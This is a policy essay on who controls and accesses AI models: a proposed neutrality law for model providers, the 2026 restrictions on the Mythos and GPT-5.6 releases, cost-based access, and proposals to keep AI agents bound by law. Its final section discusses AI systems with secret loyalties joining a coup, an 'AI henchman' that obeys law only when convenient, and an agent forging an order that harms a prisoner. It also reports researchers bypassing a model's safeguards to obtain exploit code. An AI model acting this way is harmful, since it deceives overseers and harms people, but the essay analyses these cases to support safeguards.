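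Supporters of open release reply that permanence also protects users. If a developer could recall every copy, it could cut off Ticino's translators as easily as it could cut off a criminal, and a government could order it to do so. Closed models have risks too, since thieves may steal the weights and the company may misuse them. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right that developers with modest budgets eventually produce nearly equal models, dangerous abilities will spread even if no leading company publishes its weights. Withholding the weights would then only delay that spread, though a delay can still be valuable, for instance to repair software before many people have a model that can attack it.

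A community that wants to keep its right of exclusion therefore has to use it before release. It could keep the weights on its own machines and let members use the model over the internet. CSCS already gives Swiss academics this kind of access, although it also publishes the weights. The community could then suspend members who broke the rules, as with a shared supercomputer, but members would need a say in how the operator used that power.

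## A duty on AI companies to treat customers alike

Most AI applications run on models whose weights the developer keeps private, so the developer can cut off a customer as easily as the operator of a shared supercomputer can suspend a user. The maker of an application pays for each request it sends to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a law to limit how model providers use their control over access. Providers would have to treat similarly situated customers alike, and could not give their own applications better terms than a rival's. The paper, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, uses a dispute over the coding tool Windsurf as its main example.

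### How Windsurf lost Claude and got it back

Windsurf lets programmers hand coding tasks to an AI model of their choice, and in early 2025 many chose Anthropic's Claude. By April, Windsurf's revenue was running at $100 million a year, and OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, was in talks to buy the company for about $3 billion. In early May the press reported a deal, but neither company confirmed it. Van Klinken (2025) noted in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* that Windsurf was still independent as far as outsiders knew.

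At the start of June, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would end nearly all direct access to the Claude 3.x models. Windsurf could buy some capacity from other companies that host Claude, but not enough, so it removed the models from free and trial accounts unless users had their own API key and paid Anthropic directly. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to draw people away from Claude. In a notice now online as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf stressed that it had been willing to pay for the capacity.

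Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision at a conference two days later. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), he also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships.

OpenAI never completed the purchase, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. In July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and senior researchers and licensed its technology in a $2.4 billion deal. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company a few days later. On 16 July, Windsurf's paying users regained direct access to Claude, this time to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Windsurf's new chief executive described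 the company as "friends with Anthropic again" in VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition*.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* concedes that some people will see a refusal to help OpenAI as healthy competition. It is more concerned about a second incentive, which came from Anthropic competing with Windsurf as well as supplying it. Anthropic had launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. But Anthropic restored access within days of Windsurf's sale to Cognition, which also competed with Claude Code. This suggests that Anthropic cared most about who would own Windsurf.

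### How a provider can favour its own application

A provider can use its prices to do damage similar to a refusal to supply, but harder to see. Suppose it charges makers of coding tools $10 for the use of its model behind each unit of their product, say a month's work for one programmer. A rival with $4 in other costs must charge at least $14 to break even, but the provider sells its own coding tool for $12. The rival can match that price and lose $2 on every unit, or charge more and lose customers. The provider can do this even while charging every outside customer the same $10.

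This tactic, known as a margin squeeze, also costs the provider money. Suppose that running the model costs it $3 a unit and that its other costs are $4, the same as the rival's. It earns $5 when it sells its own tool at $12, but $7 when it sells the model to the rival for $10. Each customer it takes from the rival therefore costs it $2 at first. The squeeze is profitable only if the provider makes up this loss later, for instance by raising its price to $16 and earning $9 a unit once the rival has closed.

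A rule that made the provider charge its own coding division $10 would not stop this. The division would record a loss of $2 a unit, but the company as a whole would still earn $5. To protect the rival, a regulator would have to require that the tool's price cover both the model's list price and the provider's other costs. The provider would then have to raise the tool's price to $14 or cut the model's price to $8. But if its other costs were only $2, a price of $12 would meet the requirement, and the rival would be losing money because it was less efficient.

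Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, expect providers to discriminate against rival applications mostly through the quality of inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. A provider can answer its own application's requests first, set lower limits on how many requests a rival may send, or let a rival's requests fail more often. It can keep new features to itself, or give its own application a new model months before anyone else. When a model chooses which outside tools or services to use for a task, the provider can also steer it towards the provider's own. Besanson and Celani draw on economic research which predicts that a provider may prefer to keep rivals "living but not thriving", because a healthy range of applications makes its model more attractive.

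Something like this has already happened with chips. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, which found that a large cloud company had moved a start-up down the queue for advanced chips so it could serve an AI developer it had partnered with.

### The proposed law

Ramzanali and Rajan include a draft statute that would cover anyone who offers a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt to many tasks) and the companies that own or control such a provider. The draft has no minimum size, and it defines a foundation model so broadly that a spam filter sold to other businesses would seem to qualify.

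The central clause forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, access, speed, rate limits, reliability or the versions of a model on offer. It applies even when a customer belongs to the provider, has invested in it or is its partner. The draft also bans some specific practices. A provider may not:

- bundle a model with products that customers do not need in order to use it;
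- favour its affiliates when computing capacity is scarce;
- charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once;
- use confidential business information from an application to compete with that application.

Providers would have to publish their prices, their reasons for denying service and their rules on priority. They could still sell faster service at a higher price, as long as every similar customer could buy it.

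The exceptions are for foreign adversaries, organisations on sanctions or security lists, and compliance with the law. Ramzanali and Rajan also want providers to be free to act against fraud, abuse and security risks, but their draft says that nothing in the law requires a provider to protect against malicious activity, when it should say that nothing prevents a provider from doing so. The draft has no exception for limited capacity. A provider that ran short could presumably ration everyone by the same published rule, but it could not put its own application first.

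The draft does not define "similarly situated", and the outcome of a dispute like Windsurf's would depend on what that phrase means. Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting Windsurf off. Anthropic could answer that a company about to join its chief competitor is not similarly situated to one staying independent. It could add that OpenAI might learn from Claude's answers how to improve its own models. A court could accept that argument unless Congress stated that who owns a customer is not a valid reason for treating it differently.

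Congress would also have to choose an enforcer. The options include the FTC, a new agency, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies. Congress could let state attorneys general and injured companies sue as well. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a statute because an FTC rule would face years of litigation, antitrust suits would deal with one company at a time, and companies have little reason to limit themselves voluntarily.

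### From inns to broadband

English courts required innkeepers to serve travellers without discrimination as early as the fourteenth century. Later law placed similar duties on common carriers, which must carry goods or messages on equal terms for anyone who pays. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026) traces the duty through American communications. Samuel Morse's telegraph company, set up in 1846, promised in its bylaws to send messages in order of arrival, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station". New York put the principle into law in 1848. Connecticut extended its own version to the telephone in 1879 by adding the words "or telephone" to its telegraph statutes. Congress imposed non-discrimination on railways in 1887. The central clause of the AI proposal closely follows the Communications Act of 1934.

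The nearest precedent for the conflict over Windsurf is the Carterfone decision of 1968. AT&T ran most of the American telephone network and had fought for decades to keep other companies' equipment off it. The FCC ruled that AT&T could not discriminate against such equipment, and independent firms went on to sell answering machines, fax machines and modems. AT&T only had to give these firms a connection, but a model provider supplies the main ingredient of its rivals' products. A customer can also use a model's answers to train a competing model, while telephone calls gave AT&T's customers no similar way to build a competing network.

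The legal scholar Tim Wu proposed net neutrality in 2003 to stop broadband companies from favouring some internet traffic. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted such rules, repealed them and adopted them again in 2024. A federal appeals court struck down the 2024 rules in January 2025, finding that the FCC had no authority to make them. California's 2018 net neutrality law survived a challenge from the industry. This history supports the preference for a statute and shows that states can act when federal rules fail.

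### In Congress and in Brussels

Ramzanali raised the idea of neutrality in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on telecommunications on 30 July 2026. Much of the testimony was about cybersecurity, data centres and the danger of an investment bubble, but Ramzanali also asked Congress to consider banning every provider from unreasonable discrimination in price, speed or quality, regardless of which company was ahead.

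No member of Congress appears to have introduced such a bill by early December 2026. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which three representatives introduced in March, would set requirements for openness about how developers build, train and deploy their models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026). Senate negotiators have been working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), so it could prevent states from doing for AI what California did for broadband.

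The European Union could impose this duty through an existing law, the Digital Markets Act, which stops the largest online platforms from favouring their own products. But the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Act to generative AI, according to *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026).

### Does competition already protect customers?

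The argument for a new law depends on providers having market power. Ramzanali and Rajan use figures from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, which show that Anthropic received 40% of spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in showing that company in the lead, but the case for neutrality depends on the three companies' combined share of 88%, not on which one leads. The figures also offer evidence against market power, because OpenAI's share fell from about half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025.

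Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out that a refusal to supply ruins a customer only if the customer has no alternative. Windsurf had other models to offer when Anthropic cut off its supply of Claude. TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) reports that a Windsurf executive said usage did not fall significantly during the cut-off. But the same executive called Claude's return the users' top request, and press reports at the time described frustrated users leaving for competitors.

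A larger dispute in 2026 also ended well for the customer. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would withhold future models from Cursor and stop supplying existing ones on 12 November. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms. Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

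Cursor's chief executive replied that it had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. The same day, Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. OpenAI then extended the deadline, and on 2 December it agreed to keep supplying the tool, by then renamed Grok Build. The new agreement has stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

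Few customers have SpaceX's bargaining power, however. It rents out data centres, for which Anthropic reportedly pays it $1.25 billion a month, and a start-up with ten employees has nothing comparable to offer. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports speculation that SpaceX would like OpenAI as a customer too, though nothing confirms that this influenced the deal.

Start-ups would also have fewer alternatives if all three providers refused to supply their competitors. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or service without its approval, which according to the Brookings commentary covers applications as well as models. Google and OpenAI forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models. A start-up refused by all three could still use Chinese open-weight models, but the House committee chairs who reported on that trend in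 November want American companies to rely on them less.

Competition therefore protects customers considerably at present, at least against providers that openly refuse to serve them. It protects them less against a provider that makes its service slightly worse for customers who compete with it, because those customers may not realise they have a reason to leave.

### Catching a provider that slows its rivals

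Customers can't see a provider's queue, so they can't tell whether a slow answer comes from a busy data centre, a long question, a distant server or a decision to put someone else first. A provider can also secretly make its answers worse, as Anthropic's withdrawn policy on suspected competitors shows.

Besanson and Celani propose a test that an auditor could run without access to the model's weights or anyone's private data. The auditor would send similar requests through the provider's own application and through an outside customer's account, keeping the region, service tier and type of request the same. The auditor would then compare the slowest response times, the error rates and the number of refused requests. A gap of more than about 15% that lasted for seven days would count as a warning sign unless the provider had documented, objective reasons for it. For example, if 95% of the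 provider's own requests finished within 2 seconds, the outside customer's figure could reach about 2.3 seconds without counting as a warning sign.

Such a test would catch crude discrimination but miss some subtler forms that matter. A provider could slow its service to rivals by 10% all the time without reaching the threshold, which would add six minutes to a coding job that needs an hour of the model's time. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms, since an application that runs in the same building as the model will naturally be faster. Speed tests also can't detect whether a provider steers its model toward particular tools, so Besanson and Celani also want providers to record which outside tools a model could have chosen and which it picked.

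When capacity is short, it is hard to tell whether a provider's explanation for limiting a customer's use is true. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen something closer to eightyfold, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*. A provider facing that much demand has to limit somebody's use. An auditor could check whether it limited its own application in the same way, but would need its internal records. The draft law requires providers to publish their priority policies but does not provide for audits, so its ban on hidden discrimination would be difficult to enforce without the kind of testing that Besanson and Celani describe.

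### The burden on small providers

A law meant to restrain the largest companies can end up protecting them. Anthropic or Google can easily afford lawyers to defend every discount, but a new developer with 30 employees may not be able to. New developers also often win their first large customer with a special price or a promise of early access, which the draft could make risky. The draft sets no minimum company size, so it would apply to new developers from their first sale.

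Besanson and Celani would impose duties only on providers that have become gatekeepers. A provider would qualify only if other products depend on its service and can't switch without real difficulty or expense, if it competes with its own customers, and if it is able to make their service worse. This would spare small developers, but proving all of these conditions could take years, and a start-up that had lost access to the model it relied on might not survive that long.

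A fixed threshold would be quicker. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. A similar threshold in a neutrality law would miss a small company that controlled the only good model for some specialised task, but most concerns about neutrality involve companies far above the threshold.

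### Equal terms without a vote

The proposal would improve the standing of application makers by reducing what Pettit calls domination. A provider bound by a neutrality law could not cut off a customer without a reason a court would accept, and its own application would be subject to the same rules as everyone else's. This is close to Hayek's understanding of isonomia, in which the law also binds those who hold power.

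The proposal is much further from Arendt's. It meets only one of the three demands for equality, equal treatment, and only for customers. A provider could double its price for everyone, or retire a popular model with a month's notice to all, and still comply with the law. Of the five rights, customers would get access and withdrawal on fairer terms. The provider would lose some of its freedom to exclude them but keep the rights of management and alienation.

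Customers would have no vote on what the provider trains or what its models refuse to do, and most of the people an AI system affects are not customers. If a hospital uses an application built on Claude, the application's maker could complain about slow service or an unfair price, but the patients would have no claim under the law, even if a change to the model altered their care.

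## Who may use the strongest models

A neutrality law would regulate the terms on which AI companies serve paying customers. In 2026, many customers could not buy access to the most capable models because the developer or the US government chose who could use them.

### Mythos Preview and the June order

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

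Anthropic chose all the organisations in the group. It described the kind of organisation it wanted, but published no criteria that an outsider could check and no way to contest a refusal. It invited only maintainers of open-source software to apply. Others spent two months lobbying the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). According to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026), the company expanded the group on 2 June from about 50 organisations to about 200, all of which had to meet Anthropic's security criteria.

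Hours later, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It makes the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

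The order states that this scheme is voluntary and does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that officials leave off the list cannot use the order to challenge their decision. One provision does favour organisations with little influence, directing officials to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

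### Two interventions in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. Three days later, the US government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticized the government's letter for giving no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

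The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could write the same code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government restricted one model but not others with the same ability.

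On 26 June, officials let about 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to report security risks and to work with the government on releasing future models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

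OpenAI met a similar obstacle before releasing GPT-5.6, when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government published criteria for choosing the companies, and those left out had no official channel for asking why. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. The government cleared a broad release on 8 July.

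The order's voluntary framework was supposed to make this process more regular. The administration finished it by the deadline at the start of August and briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies on it on 4 August. The text is not classified, but the administration did not publish it, according to The Next Web. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define the term. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that a developer not at the briefing would have to decide whether to join without having seen the rules. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

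### Applying for Mythos 5.2

By November, Anthropic had replaced invitations with applications. Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable 5.2, whose safeguards pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models. Security professionals whose work the safeguards block can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers.

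| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Attacking systems with the owner's permission to test them | Organisations | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | The same for critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

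Anthropic decides who gets access to the first two tiers and reviews every application for the third with the US government. For the middle tier, it publishes lists of the evidence it wants. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify if it has been registered for a year, has public information about its services, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. Providing the listed evidence does not guarantee approval.

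Anthropic emails applicants a decision but does not promise an individual explanation. An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave some general reasons for refusal, such as Anthropic being unable to confirm who an applicant is, or the applicant mainly serving military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic also considers whether an organisation could be forced to hand over its access under the laws of the country where it operates, which, unlike its security, it can't change.

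Refused applicants may reapply after seven days, but the rules mention no independent appeal. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Biomedical researchers have a separate programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's sign-up form, *Claude Mythos access*, covers both fields and lists no criteria. Organisations leave their details, and Anthropic contacts those that may be eligible.

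### The case for a head start

Attackers can use a software flaw as soon as they find it, but defenders have to write a repair, test it and get people to install it. According to CyberScoop, three security organisations concluded in a joint report that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

Mythos Preview gave them reason to worry. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. By early June, Anthropic's partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws.

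As an invented example of the value of a head start, suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used programs, and their maintainers can repair 60 a week. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can immediately start looking for all 1,000. If the maintainers get it nine weeks earlier, the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, they can repair 540 before attackers get the model. Everyone who installs the repairs is safer, including people who were refused the model. Organisations that write their own software gain less, because nobody else will look for the flaws in it.

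Safeguards alone can't replace this head start. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently build safeguards that nobody can get around, so it has good reason to be careful about who gets a version of a model with fewer of them.

### Restriction at someone's discretion

Equal standing is compatible with restrictions. A pharmacist may stock morphine and most people may not, but anyone can find out how to become a pharmacist, all candidates take the same examinations, and a pharmacist who loses their licence can challenge the decision. The objection to the releases of 2026 is that a company or a few officials could choose among applicants without having to follow any public rule.

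That kind of discretion gives whoever holds it power even over people who are never refused access. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services, were among Anthropic's first partners. A smaller competitor that wanted to join them had good reason to avoid criticising Anthropic in public. In Pettit's terms, the competitor is dominated even if Anthropic treats it well. If the government made the decision instead, it would hold the same power.

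The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, makes the argument against the government's version. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) holds that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, so the voluntary framework is voluntary in name only. It imagines officials secretly granting early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and refusing it to the Democratic one. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. These are hypothetical cases, and the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the executive a clear power to restrict models temporarily, with three safeguards:

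- **Disclosure** would oblige the government to reveal its restrictions.
- **Judicial review** would let the people affected challenge a restriction in court.
- **Congressional override** would let Congress reverse one.

The safeguards would apply whichever legal power the government used, and would cover open-weight models too. Disclosure would be the strongest safeguard against secret favouritism. Officials could publish the list of approved organisations and the reasons for choosing them without revealing the classified test. Judicial review would often come too late. The limit on GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days, and few courts reach a final decision that quickly, though a judge could suspend a restriction in the meantime. A congressional override would be hard to pass as an ordinary law, because the president could veto it. If a restriction instead lapsed unless Congress renewed it, those who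 wanted to keep it would have to win the vote.

Anthropic also wants a statutory process for blocking unsafe models, one that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its own programme does not yet meet all of these standards in how it treats applicants it refuses.

### Countries without a frontier developer

The June controls divided users by nationality. This matters most to "middle powers", countries with some international influence but no frontier developer of their own. In *Cut Off*, Leicht argues that their access to the best models will become scarce, for three reasons.

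The first constraint is security, including developers' fear of distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The second is compute. An extra copy of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing, but every answer from a frontier model uses chips that could serve someone else. Falling prices don't solve this, because last year's model becomes cheap while the newest one stays expensive. Finally, once the US government controls access for security reasons, it may use that control as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations.

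Leicht expects new models to go first to US security agencies, then to trusted American firms, then to approved companies elsewhere, and to reach everyone only when the next generation is on its way. Events have partly confirmed this. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, but a public model of the same class arrived only nine weeks after Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide within three weeks of its suspension.

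Leicht's main remedy is for a middle power to offer American companies cheap energy for data centres on its territory in exchange for contractually guaranteed access to their frontier models. A company that broke the contract would be left with an expensive data centre and no power. The plan's weak point is that the US government is not a party to the contract. The June directive covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so a data centre in their own country would not have helped them. Leicht answers that companies with billions invested abroad would lobby hard against such an order. That may be true, but the middle power would still depend on those companies' lobbying.

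### Who can afford enough AI

Cost can also limit people's access to strong AI. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Frazier (2026) warns of a society in which justice, opportunity and self-government go to those with the largest AI budgets. Frazier gives the example of a Texas taqueria owner whose landlord and insurer both use AI against her, while her free chatbot stops after five exchanges.

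The evidence for such a gap is still thin. Frazier cites *Washington Post* reporting that people in richer areas use AI more, and a Microsoft estimate that 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, use AI agents. The Microsoft estimate does not show that smaller companies lack them. The evidence that access would be valuable is stronger. In a study by the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko, law professors comparing answers to complex legal questions preferred the AI's answers to their colleagues' 75% of the time.

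*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides inequality in access to AI agents into availability, quality and quantity. Suppose a tenant and a property company each have an agent to negotiate the rent, so availability is equal. The company may still have an advantage in quality, if its agent runs on a better model, and in quantity, if it can run 500 agents at once while the tenant's stops at a monthly limit. Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because they act on their owners' behalf and compete directly with one another. A slower computer would not stop a tenant from arguing their own case, but a weaker agent may lose the negotiation for them. Sharp and colleagues also think that agents could reduce inequality under the right conditions, presumably by helping people such as a tenant who could never have afforded a lawyer.

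Frazier proposes a "token floor", a monthly allowance of AI use for every American that people could spend with any certified provider. An AI Access Fund would pay for it, using money from a charge on large frontier developers or from an existing fund that subsidises telephone and broadband access. Because people could switch providers, they would depend less on any one company than under Altman's universal basic compute, although whoever certified the providers would gain some power.

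Frazier does not set the size of the allowance, and its cost depends heavily on the model. If 250 million people each used a million tokens of input and 250,000 of output a month, Fable 5.2 would cost $18 per person per month, or $54 billion a year, at its list prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest version, would cost $2.50 per person per month, or $7.5 billion a year, at its June prices of $1 and $6. A government with a fixed budget would have to choose between giving people more tokens and giving them a stronger model. Neither allowance would give anyone access to Mythos 5.2, which requires approval as well as money.

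### Project Isonomia

Project Resilience's *Project Isonomia*, named after the Greek ideal, aims to define a universal minimum standard of access to unbiased, uncensored and culturally appropriate AI. The standard would be modelled on the United Nations' work on the right to food and would describe what people can do with AI, not the technology they use. The project also calls for international standards prohibiting "geofencing" (blocking users by location) where it denies a population equivalent access.

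A public benchmark would track each country's progress. One of its scores is the percentage of major language model families that people in a country can use without restriction. A country with access to six of eight families would score 75 whether it lacked the two strongest or the two weakest, so the score could miss the kind of exclusion that worries Leicht. Other measures cover censorship, political bias and how well models handle local languages.

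Project Isonomia is still a plan. It has no code and is looking for data, computing power and institutional partners. It has not yet defined the minimum. It will also have to decide when security justifies a restriction, because a flat ban on geofencing would rule out some reasonable controls.

### Five questions for any restriction

Someone who wants to know whether a restriction on a model respects equal standing can ask five questions:

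1. Has the decision-maker published the criteria, so that applicants know what they have to show?
2. Does it treat like cases alike, including its own partners and allies?
3. Does it give refused applicants reasons specific enough to answer?
4. Can they appeal to somebody who did not make the decision and does not answer to whoever did?
5. Does the restriction end on a set date unless the decision-maker justifies it again?

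| | Mythos Preview, April | GPT-5.6, June | Mythos 5.2 for security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No | No | Yes for most applicants, in varying detail |
| Like cases alike | Outsiders could not check | Outsiders could not check | Partly |
| Reasons given | Not promised | Not promised | General grounds only |
| Independent appeal | No | No | No |
| Expiry date | No | No, but it ended after 12 days | No |

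Mythos 5.2 gets only "partly" on the second question because Anthropic moved existing members of Project Glasswing into the top tier without requiring new approval for current models, while newcomers face a full review. An expiry date matters because the restriction is justified as a way to give defenders time. Once defenders have had that time, or attackers can get the same abilities from another model, the restriction needs a new justification.

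The need for secrecy complicates the third and fourth questions, because a detailed refusal could show an attacker how to pass next time. A reviewer with a security clearance could see the full reasons and give the applicant a summary. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body drawn from companies and the public sector might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals, provided that neither Anthropic nor the officials who review Anthropic's applicants could dismiss its members.

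## One law for officials, companies and AI agents

An official or executive who meets every published criterion for using a strong model can still use it to break the law. Officials and executives have always needed other people to carry out their plans, and some of those people refuse. Several proposals try to keep everyone bound by the law even when they hand the work to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

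### Coups without accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways in which AI could free a plotter from depending on other people's cooperation:

- A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.
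- The head of an AI project could build in secret loyalties, so that military systems pass every security test and later take part in a coup.
- A few insiders could keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or breaking into computers.

Needing accomplices makes a plot less likely to succeed. Suppose a plot needs ten officers, and each independently has a 70% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Ten copies of one AI model given the same order will probably all obey or all refuse, so if the model obeys such orders 70% of the time, the plot has a 70% chance. To give the same protection as the officers, the model would have to refuse about 97% of the time. Real officers watch one another and may all obey out of fear, so they are a weaker check than this calculation implies.

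Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to adopt rules against using AI to seize power, and to back them with strong security and outside audits for secret loyalties. They also want developers to share their most capable systems with several independent institutions, so that a legislature, for example, could examine the executive's plans with AI as good as the executive's own. They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If three independently built models shared the ten posts in the example, and each had a 70% chance of obeying, the plot's chance of success would fall from 70% to 34%. The benefit shrinks if the suppliers train their models on similar data or on one another's output, because the models may share weaknesses.

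Sharing capabilities also gives more people the chance to misuse or leak them. Giving a system to a legislature and a few other public bodies is much less risky than publishing its weights, but if the executive chooses those bodies, it can leave out the ones most likely to object.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should require AI agents to refuse illegal actions, at least in high-stakes work such as government. A law-following agent is loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which obeys a law only when breaking it would do its boss more harm than good, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police.

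The proposal would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. The law already separates the two for small children, who have rights but few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the objection that an agent is only a tool, and that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, by arguing that if a knife could detect an imminent murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to. Developers and users would also remain responsible. The same principle already applies to human employees, who need not follow unlawful instructions and cannot escape liability by pointing to their orders.

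In one of the article's examples, a prisoner must take medicine every day for a month or suffer permanent damage to his eyesight. After he says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden makes an example of him by forging a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to withhold the medicine. The US Constitution forbids officials to be deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs. But his lawyer cannot call back until the next day, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. He can still sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages.

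If an AI agent ran the prison and forged the same note, the prisoner would have nobody to sue. The agent is not a legal person, the state is immune, and the medical staff acted on a note they had reason to believe.

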